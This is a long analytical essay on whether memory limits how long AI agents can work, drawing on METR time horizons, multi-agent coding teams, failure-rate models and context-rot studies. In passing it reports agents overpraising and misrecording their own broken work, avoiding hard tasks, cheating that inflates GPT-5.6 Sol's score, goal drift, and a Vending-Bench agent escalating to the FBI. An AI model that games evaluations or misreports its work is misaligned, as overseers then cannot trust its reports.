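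In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, doubts that long unattended runs are reliable. He says that where people really had left agents alone, the agents had not worked reliably. He recommends mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. The results usually suggest that the code is probably broken without the developers realising. A million lines of unchecked code are therefore weak evidence that a team of agents can replace a longer context.

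Mathematics largely avoids this problem, because a computer can check a finished proof. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and took 88 hours. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. Producing a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

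If that group produced all the tokens, each agent wrote about 13 million, or about 13 times what a million-token window can hold. The agents must have relied on summaries, messages or notes, although OpenAI does not describe how they managed their contexts. During the run, OpenAI also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further. The new version could not simply reuse the old one's KV caches, so the agents' progress almost certainly passed to it as text.

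OpenAI's staff helped coordinate the agents by moving some over from other problems and giving them the solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. The staff also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI did not try the same problem with fewer agents and longer contexts, so it is unclear how much the size of the team mattered.

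### Bad notes and poor coordination

Notes can be wrong from the start. Anthropic found that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it even when it is mediocre. An agent might record a broken feature as finished, and the agent in the next session would have little reason to check it. Anthropic added a separate agent to click through the program as a user would. In one comparison, a single agent built a game-making program whose games did not respond to the controls. A team of three agents, including the tester, built one that worked, at over 20 times the cost. The team also attempted a much larger program, so checking was not the only reason for the extra cost.

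Notes can also become outdated when the user changes a requirement or another agent changes the code. They are plain text, so a person can correct them, but they are also easy to tamper with. A software fault can be harder to notice. Son and colleagues found that an early version of their system had been saving records that nothing ever read, without producing any error.

The hardest problem is knowledge that nobody thought to write down. Suppose an agent tries three ways to fix a fault and records only the one that worked. A later agent might waste an hour repeating one of the failed attempts, or undo the fix because it looks unnecessarily complicated. The main advantage of a longer context over notes is probably that it would keep the failed attempts without anyone having to decide that they mattered.

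Teams also spend time on coordination. At first, Cursor's agents chose their own tasks using a shared file, which they had to lock before editing. Some held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. When Cursor removed the locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Separating planners from workers solved most of these problems, but Lin says some agents still run for far too long.

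Better models need less of this structure. Anthropic's team of agents originally built programs one feature at a time, with a test after each. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into features and tested only at the end. It kept the planner, because without one the agent started coding too soon and built a simpler program.

### Which tasks can be split

A task is easy to split among agents if each can work on its part without seeing the others, and if each result is much shorter than the material the agent read. Searching a thousand documents meets both conditions. Finding a fault that arises only when three distant parts of a program interact may meet neither, because an agent that sees one part can't tell which details to report.

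The model also has to divide the task well. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems whose steps depend on one another.

| Subject | Ordinary model | Recursive model | Recursive model with hints on how to divide the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
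| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, the recursive model did much worse than the ordinary one until it received the hints. Many of these problems could evidently be split, but the model didn't find a way to split them without the hints.

Splitting a task changes the hardware it needs. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 gigabytes for a single context of a million tokens, but if 20 agents each read 50,000 tokens, each needs only about 26. If they work one after another, the server never needs more than that at once. If they all work at the same time, the total is again 516 gigabytes, but it can be spread over separate machines with ordinary network links, because the agents exchange only short texts. (Each machine does need its own copy of the weights.) Splitting also reduces computation. Dividing L tokens equally among n agents cuts the number of attention comparisons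 from about L² to

n × (L/n)² = L²/n

With 20 agents, that is a twentieth as many, not counting the work of combining their results.

If a task can't be split, the whole cache has to be in memory the model can read quickly, and the model has to be good at using a context that long. Designs like DeepSeek V4 Pro's have made the memory much easier to provide, so the more serious limit is likely to be how well such models use a long context.

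Dividing the work among agents removes the need for one very long context, but it also makes it practical to use far more agents, and a large team can still need a great deal of memory. If 10,000 agents each had 100,000 tokens of context, their caches would take up about 516 terabytes with Llama's design and about 5 terabytes with DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

### Learning during use

A developer could also store what an agent learns in the model's weights. The developer would collect records of the agent's work, turn them into training examples, train the model further and check that it had not lost other abilities. The agent could then use what it had learned without searching for it or using any of its context window. Training on full records might also preserve lessons missing from the agent's notes.

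Training a model poses considerable practical problems. It takes more memory than running the model. If every customer had a separately trained model, a server could no longer read one set of weights for all of them, although training a small add-on to shared weights would lessen this problem. Each update would also make existing KV caches out of date. An error in the weights would be much harder to find and remove than an error in a file.

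Huang and colleagues list continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its experience, among six open challenges for agent memory. So far, training has done more to improve how models use external memory. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 recorded runs of a larger model working as a recursive model. Qwen3-8B's scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%, because it had learned how to examine long inputs in general rather than the contents of particular ones.

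The coding agents at Cursor and Anthropic kept their progress in files and code, not in the models' weights. OpenAI's switch to a further-trained model during the Navier–Stokes run came closer to learning during the task, but OpenAI does not say that the training included anything the agents had discovered about the problem.

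## Have agents' task lengths grown in step with memory?

Summaries, notes and teamwork let agents keep working after a context window fills up, so scarce memory may not have limited the length of tasks they can do. One way to check is to compare the growth rates of task length and memory, which should have been roughly similar if memory had been the main limit.

The best data on task length come from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert.

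### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, in use since January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow person.
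2. An agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff then check for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens than they were allowed.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports where it crosses 80%.

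Some tasks have no reliable human completion time, usually because too few people succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which works out as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is then

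h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR calculates a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon is only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. An agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon can therefore still fail nearly a fifth of one-hour tasks.

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how many hours it would take a person. It doesn't measure how many tokens an agent uses or how long it runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it treats searching for a few facts in ten million words the same way. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. The agent therefore needs to remember its earlier steps, but METR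 leaves out the tasks that would strain a KV cache most, which are those that are long only because there is so much to read.

### The growth since 2023

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian cite looking up a fact on Google as an example of a task at that level. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours (95% interval: 8.5 to 55 hours). That is at least 240 times GPT-4's horizon, about three years after GPT-4's release.

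In January 2026, METR estimated that agents' time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The estimated doubling time was about seven months since 2019 and 89 days since 2024.

These estimates were made before March 2026, when METR removed from its fitting program a penalty that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The change lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and tended to raise those of weak models, so the true doubling time since 2023 is probably a little longer than 131 days.

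METR's growth rate is more reliable than its individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would affect both GPT-4 and Claude, so it would largely cancel out of the 240-fold increase.

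The increase is hard to interpret, though, because longer tasks aren't always much harder for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty and found that it barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the progress made by GPT-4's successors was within that range. Beyond it, from 30 minutes to 16 hours, the increase is 32-fold.

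### Why measurements above 16 hours are unreliable

METR warns that its 2026 suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. None is longer than 30 hours.

To estimate an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours and found that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon.

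With so few long tasks remaining, the estimate depends heavily on other details of the data. When METR's analysts recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though that would be a better performance. It fell because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to account for a few careless failures on easy tasks. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the task lengths would probably reduce it by 25–40%.

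Longer tasks are hard to design as well as expensive to time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most work taking a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained. Most human projects that take months need collaboration, and METR (2026) notes that its suite contains no collaborative tasks.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.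 A 40-hour horizon would be 600 times GPT-4's. Because the tasks have changed, this figure isn't strictly comparable with the older series.

The newer models did worse on tasks that depended on judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The time horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers.

### Task length, context windows and chips

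The table lists METR's horizon estimates alongside each model's maximum context window and the HBM on Nvidia's leading chip at the time. The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate the March correction.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Context window (tokens) | Leading Nvidia chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 8,000 or 32,000 | H100, 80 GB |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 4 minutes | 128,000 | H100, 80 GB |
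| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 128,000 | H200, 141 GB |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 200,000 | B200, 192 GB |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 200,000 | B200, 192 GB |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 200,000 | B300, 288 GB |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1 million | B300, 288 GB |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 1 million | B300, 288 GB |

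HBM per chip rose 3.6-fold, doubling about every 20 months, while the time horizon rose at least 240-fold, doubling about every four and a half months. If horizons had grown only as fast as HBM per chip, the best agents of spring 2026 would have had a time horizon of about 14 minutes. The measurement problems above are far too small to explain the difference.

(The chip column shows what Nvidia was selling, which may not be what ran these models. Anthropic, for example, also uses chips from Google and Amazon.)

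Task horizons did not grow in step with context windows either. METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the version of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window. GPT-4 Turbo had four times the window and a horizon of 3.6 minutes. On METR's earlier set of tasks, the two scored 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, so the larger window may have helped modestly, though the models also differed in other ways. Google offered a million-token window with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, when the best horizons METR measured were still in minutes.

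The Claude models' task horizon, by contrast, rose more than fivefold between February and November 2025 while their context window stayed at 200,000 tokens. It then roughly doubled with Opus 4.6, whose window was five times as long. The longer window may have helped, but the uncertainty intervals for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overlap, and the horizon was already rising quickly before the window changed.

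### Counting memory in other ways

HBM per chip is a poor measure of the memory available to an agent, because providers spread large models over many chips. An ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. Epoch AI lists 20.7 terabytes, or 32 times as much, for Nvidia's rack-sized GB300 system, which links 72 chips. Companies have also installed far more of these machines.

Models now also need less memory per token, especially DeepSeek V4 Pro. In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B with its weights rounded to 8 bits would have filled 405 of the 640 gigabytes on eight H100s, leaving room for about 455,000 tokens of history. In the AgentX tests, a B300 server running DeepSeek V4 Pro held about 43 million tokens.

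| Measure | Earlier | Later | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% time horizon | 4 minutes | at least 16 hours | at least 240-fold |
| HBM per leading Nvidia chip | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6-fold |
| HBM in one linked system | 640 GB | 20.7 TB | 32-fold |
| Context window | 32,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 31-fold |
| Session history that fits on one server | 455,000 tokens | 43 million tokens | about 95-fold |

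The mismatch looks much less decisive in the last row, which covers only about two years. Horizons rose roughly 190-fold from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview in a similar period. Someone who thinks memory is the main limit could reasonably argue that the supply of usable memory has grown almost as fast as task length.

However, the Llama and DeepSeek figures may not represent the models METR tested, whose designs are secret. Nearly everything in AI grew quickly in these years, including computing power, training data and the amount of reinforcement learning, so a similar rate of growth is weak evidence of a cause. The comparison is strong evidence against HBM per chip being the main limit, but it can't rule out memory in the wider sense.

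### Do METR's tasks fill a context window?

If agents finish METR's tasks with most of the context window unused, a longer window could hardly help them. METR caps the tokens an agent can use in each run and checks afterwards whether the cap was high enough, but its description of the method gives no figures. Other records of agents at work allow a rough estimate of token use.

In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median step added about 1,100 tokens of input and output to the history. At that rate, a 32,000-token window lasts about 30 steps, a 200,000-token window about 180 and a million-token window about 900. A person needs only a few steps to look up a fact, so GPT-4 probably had plenty of room on tasks near its time horizon and failed half of them for other reasons.

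The longest tasks in METR's suite, however, could well overflow a window of 200,000 tokens. They are similar to the work in Salle and colleagues' tests, which gave agents 6 to 10 hours. In those tests, GPT-5.4 filled a 160,000-token history about 15 times, for a total of more than 2 million tokens. When it compacted its history at 380,000 tokens instead, it did so only twice, which implies a total of about a million, perhaps because it had less to reread. It scored about the same at both thresholds, so an agent can overflow its window without failing. METR sometimes uses Claude Code or Codex as the scaffold, and both can compact an agent's history.

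Dividing the window by the time horizon shows how the balance has shifted.

| Model | Tokens of window per minute of human work at the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (32,000-token version) | 8,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 630 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at most 1,040 |

Relative to the length of the tasks it could do, GPT-4's context window was more than seven times as large as Mythos Preview's. Later agents reached a horizon of hours with much less context per minute of work, so GPT-4's window was not what limited it. The later agents may have made fewer mistakes and read fewer irrelevant files, or they may have relied more on summaries. By 2026 the margin was much thinner, so the window could become a limit for future agents.

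Cotra gives a reason to doubt that the need for context will keep rising with task length. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among people because the right next step depends on everything before it, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces that different people can work on at once. If the same holds for agents, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size by keeping good records and delegating. Cotra expects this to work for many software projects, though not completely, because people on a long project benefit from an overall understanding that never gets written down.

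### Memory used in training

Cheaper memory could also have lengthened horizons indirectly, by making it affordable to train models on long tasks. In reinforcement learning, developers want to run many of a model's attempts at a task at once, and each attempt has its own history to keep in memory.

If a round of training makes 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, and each attempt reaches 119,000 tokens, there are 1,024 histories to hold in memory. A server with eight B200 chips can hold 11 such histories for Llama 3.1 405B, so holding them all would take 94 servers. The same type of server had room for about 22 million tokens with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 185 histories, so 6 servers would be enough. Updating the weights then takes still more memory, because the chips must keep intermediate results for every token in an attempt until they have calculated the adjustments.

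A model trained this way might do better on long tasks even when its own history is short, because it would have practiced planning, checking its work and recovering from mistakes over hundreds of steps. In that case, memory would have contributed to the growth in horizons even if no agent ran out of memory during METR's tests.

The timing fits this explanation, but it fits others too. Leading Nvidia chips had 80 gigabytes of HBM from late 2020 until 2024. The amount then began to rise, and time horizons started growing faster at about the same time. *METR Time Horizons* puts their growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Developers also began spending much more on reinforcement learning in this period. The same post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer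 expand so quickly.

If training depended mainly on HBM per chip, growth in task length should also slow because Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips have only about 3% more HBM than the previous generation. In METR's November update, task length was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, so there was no sign of a slowdown by then. That is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because developers probably trained most of the models in that update on older chips.

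Li and colleagues showed, by training models with compaction, that long attempts don't always need a long context. More memory probably made training on long tasks cheaper and simpler, but developers could do it with less.

### An experiment to isolate memory

The historical comparison can't settle the question because each new model differs from the last in many ways at once. An experiment would have to keep the model the same and change only its memory.

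To measure the effect of the context window, a tester could run one model on the same long tasks with limits of 50,000, 200,000 and a million tokens, then fit a time horizon for each limit. The scaffold, the total number of tokens and the time allowed would stay the same, and the agent could use compaction at every setting. Context would be limiting the agent if the horizon rose steadily with the window, but something else would be if the horizon levelled off at 200,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues came close to this design when they varied the compaction threshold, but they used only a handful of tasks and did not calculate a time horizon.

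METR has shown that comparisons within one model can detect fairly small effects. When it changed the software that runs its tests, it ran five models on the same tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old program to 6.0 with the new one, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. The intervals around these figures overlapped widely, but a task-by-task comparison showed that both models did significantly better with the old program. A test of memory would therefore have to keep the scaffold fixed, since a change of software alone can move a horizon by a third. It would also need many more than METR's 31 tasks longer than 8 hours, because memory should affect those most.

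HBM needs a separate test, because extra HBM only makes a given model's work faster or cheaper. The tester would have to give the agent a fixed budget or deadline, vary the server's cache space, much as Hong and colleagues did, and measure how many long tasks the agent completes. Without a budget or deadline, extra HBM should have almost no effect on that number.

Testing whether memory helps through training would require training two copies of a model on the same kinds of task, with the same amount of computing power. One would train on attempts of up to 50,000 tokens and the other on attempts of up to 500,000. Researchers would then run both on METR's tests with the same context window. If the second copy had a much longer horizon, memory would have helped through training, even if neither copy filled its window during the test. This would be by far the most expensive of the experiments,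 and only a company that trains large models could run it at a realistic scale.

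## What makes agents fail on long tasks, apart from a full memory?

Until someone runs experiments like those, the best evidence about memory's role comes from how agents fail. An agent with plenty of room in its context window can still make a careless mistake, lack a skill the task needs, overlook something in its own history, drift from its goal or use up its budget. More memory would prevent only some of these failures.

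### Mistakes that add up

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of success and one bad step ruins the task, the agent gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a model in which the risk of failure is the same for every minute that the task would take a person. The chance of success is then

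P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's length in human time and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through Monday's work and then Tuesday's. Ord argued that a good fit would be indirect evidence that tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

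Setting P to 0.8 in the model gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h, which we can test against METR's data. When Ord proposed the model, the best agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, which matches the predicted 0.32 within the margin of error.

Newer models fit less well. METR first published horizons of 14.5 hours and about 1 hour for Claude Opus 4.6, then corrected them in March 2026. The table compares predictions with measurements for four models: Claude Opus 4.6, using the corrected figures, and three that METR added later.

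| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 1 h 50 min | 54 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 53 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

(GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, is no use for this comparison. METR (2026) warns that its result depends heavily on the scoring. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.)

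All four agents are less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.6 would have a 93% chance of success on a 70-minute task, but METR's curve puts it at 80%.

Part of the gap comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten METR's curve. Without the failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, METR puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 9 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over 2 hours. A constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, so most of the mismatch disappears. Errors in the task lengths also contribute. METR's rough adjustment for them gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, about half of the 2 hours 27 minutes that a constant failure rate would predict.

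When an agent fails an easy 15-minute task, the cause is almost certainly something other than a full memory, because the task takes up only a small part of a large context window.

The choice of curve matters a lot to anyone who needs high reliability. For Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's own curve implies about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks.

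### Whether the risk falls during a task

One explanation for the mismatch is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. A k of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon that is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, close to the ratio for GPT-5.4.

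This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A declining rate would help long runs, since an agent that had survived the difficult opening would be fairly safe afterwards.

People showed an even stronger pattern, with a k of about 0.37. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Since 12 hours is eight half-lives, a constant failure rate would leave only 0.4%, not the 6.25% given in Ord's 2025 paper. People may be better than agents at noticing and repairing mistakes, but the pattern may also arise because the data mix people of different ability.

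A curve across many tasks can't show what happens within one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 50 hours on half of all tasks and 2 hours on the other half. The risk of failure stays constant during every task, yet the combined results give a 50% horizon of 6.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.4 hours, a ratio of 0.20. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, and the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

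Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less, a suitable mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk of failure, would produce exactly METR's curve for that agent. A risk that rises during each task could also produce it.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. If the risk is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so the chance that both attempts succeed should equal the chance of succeeding once at the two-hour task. If the risk falls during a task, the single task with that same chance of success should be longer than two hours, and if the risk rises, it should be shorter.

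Zhao applied this test to METR's records. The median model in the current suite matched at about 1.6 times the length, and no model in the main analyses was clearly above 2. For the five leading models in METR's older suite, this multiple was clearly below 2 even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times.

That might mean that mistakes compound, making an agent more likely to fail as a task goes on. But the result is fragile, because none of the ten leading models was clearly below 2 when Zhao used only tasks in the current suite that people had actually timed. The test also can't distinguish a rising risk of failure from a mix of tasks that an agent always passes and tasks it always fails. With such a mix, two attempts both succeed as often as one does, so the match comes at the original length and the figure is below 2.

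### Skills the agent doesn't have

On many of METR's tasks, an agent seems to succeed either almost every time or almost never. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

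Chance alone can't produce results this consistent. If every task had a 50% chance of success and METR ran each one six times, only about 3% of the tasks would have the same result every time, but about two-thirds did. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's whole suite, where 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same result throughout. They would have expected about 60% if each attempt's outcome depended only on the task's length and the agent's general ability.

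The natural explanation is that tasks of the same length need different skills. One two-hour task might require an algorithm that GPT-5 can implement reliably, while another might require a kind of debugging it can't do. Chance errors still matter for the one-third of tasks with mixed results.

An agent can fail every attempt at a task even if it has the skills required. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, it would fail six times in a row more than half the time. A faulty task, a token limit that is too low, or a context window that is too small could also stop every attempt, though METR's figures give no sign that small context windows were a common cause on two-hour tasks.

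A new model sometimes succeeds consistently at a task that its predecessor always failed. Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded at one of METR's public tasks, which involves training a small chat model with reinforcement learning, but Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On another, which involves finding a formula to fit data, the success rate rose from 0% to 83%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks. Better skills are the most likely reason, but Opus 4.6 also had a context window five times as long, so these cases don't completely rule out memory as an explanation.

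METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much better at using tools and at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. Agents still struggled when a task gave them no clear feedback or when they had to look for information that nobody had pointed out. A larger context window does not by itself help an agent work out what information it needs.

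### Poor use of a long history

An agent can also fail because it makes poor use of the text in its context window. Nelson Liu and colleagues described an early form of this problem in *Lost in the Middle* (2024). They gave models several documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The models did best when the answer was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle.

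Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer inputs usually come with harder questions, so Chroma kept the question the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text. In one test, the model had to find a sentence giving a college classmate's best writing advice. All the models became less reliable as the input grew, and they declined faster when the question's wording was less similar to the answer's.

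Accuracy fell further when Chroma added sentences that nearly answered the question, such as advice from a college professor when the question asked about a classmate, or advice that the writer no longer believed. Even one such sentence reduced accuracy, and the loss grew with the length of the input. An agent's history is full of similarly misleading text. After five edits to a settings file, the history may contain five versions of the file, four of them out of date.

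In another test, models answered questions about long chat histories, once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens) and once with the whole history (about 113,000 tokens). Every model did much better with the short version. The whole history is about as long as a typical coding agent's, so the problem can appear well before a large context window is full. Claude models often replied that the history didn't contain the answer, while in the tests with misleading sentences GPT models tended to give confident wrong answers.

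The answer's position made no notable difference in Chroma's search test, so newer models may have largely overcome the original "lost in the middle" effect on simple questions. But when models had to copy a long list of repeated words containing one odd word, they placed the odd word correctly more often if it came near the start.

Chroma sells software for retrieving relevant passages, so it benefits if people believe that long inputs work badly. But it published its code, and keeping the question fixed while varying the padding is a fair way to isolate the effect of length. The results are weak evidence of how much context rot harms an agent's work in practice, because an agent can reread a file or run a test when it is unsure.

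Models released in 2026 use long contexts better than earlier models, but still imperfectly. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test with eight similar items hidden in a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fourfold improvement within a few months suggests that training strongly affects how well a model uses its window. There is still reason to keep an agent's history short, since even Opus 4.6 missed about a quarter of the items at full length.

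### Losing direction

Some agents fail even when every step is easy. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine business. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a small daily fee, and a run can use more than 20 million tokens. In most runs the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and search them.

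Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Breakdowns typically began with a small misunderstanding, such as assuming an order had arrived when it was still on its way. The agent then drew further wrong conclusions from it and often never returned to selling. In one run, Claude closed the business, decided that the continuing daily fee was a crime, and tried to report it to the FBI.

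Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when the context window filled and when these breakdowns occurred. This is evidence against a sudden failure when memory runs out, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect. A window of 30,000 tokens fills early in a run of 20 million, so the agent spends nearly all its time without most of its history and could make a mistake at any point because it lacks a fact. The stronger evidence against memory as the cause is that the agent often had the relevant facts in view and misinterpreted them.

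Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. It simulates a year of running a business that starts with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. The better models can evidently stay on course through a very long series of simple decisions, which the models of early 2025 couldn't do reliably.

An agent can also remain coherent while gradually drifting towards the wrong goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by giving agents an explicit goal, then putting them in situations that pushed them towards a competing one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost entirely to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent.

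The drift coincided with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context. An agent that has made fifty decisions of one kind has fifty examples of them in its context, but only one instruction at the beginning. That instruction is still in the context window, unlike a rule that a summary left out, but the agent's own recent behaviour outweighs it.

### Running out of money or time

An agent may have the skills to finish a task but run out of budget first. Most failures in CompAct-Bench were of this kind, and METR's evaluators thought GPT-5 could have benefited from a larger token limit.

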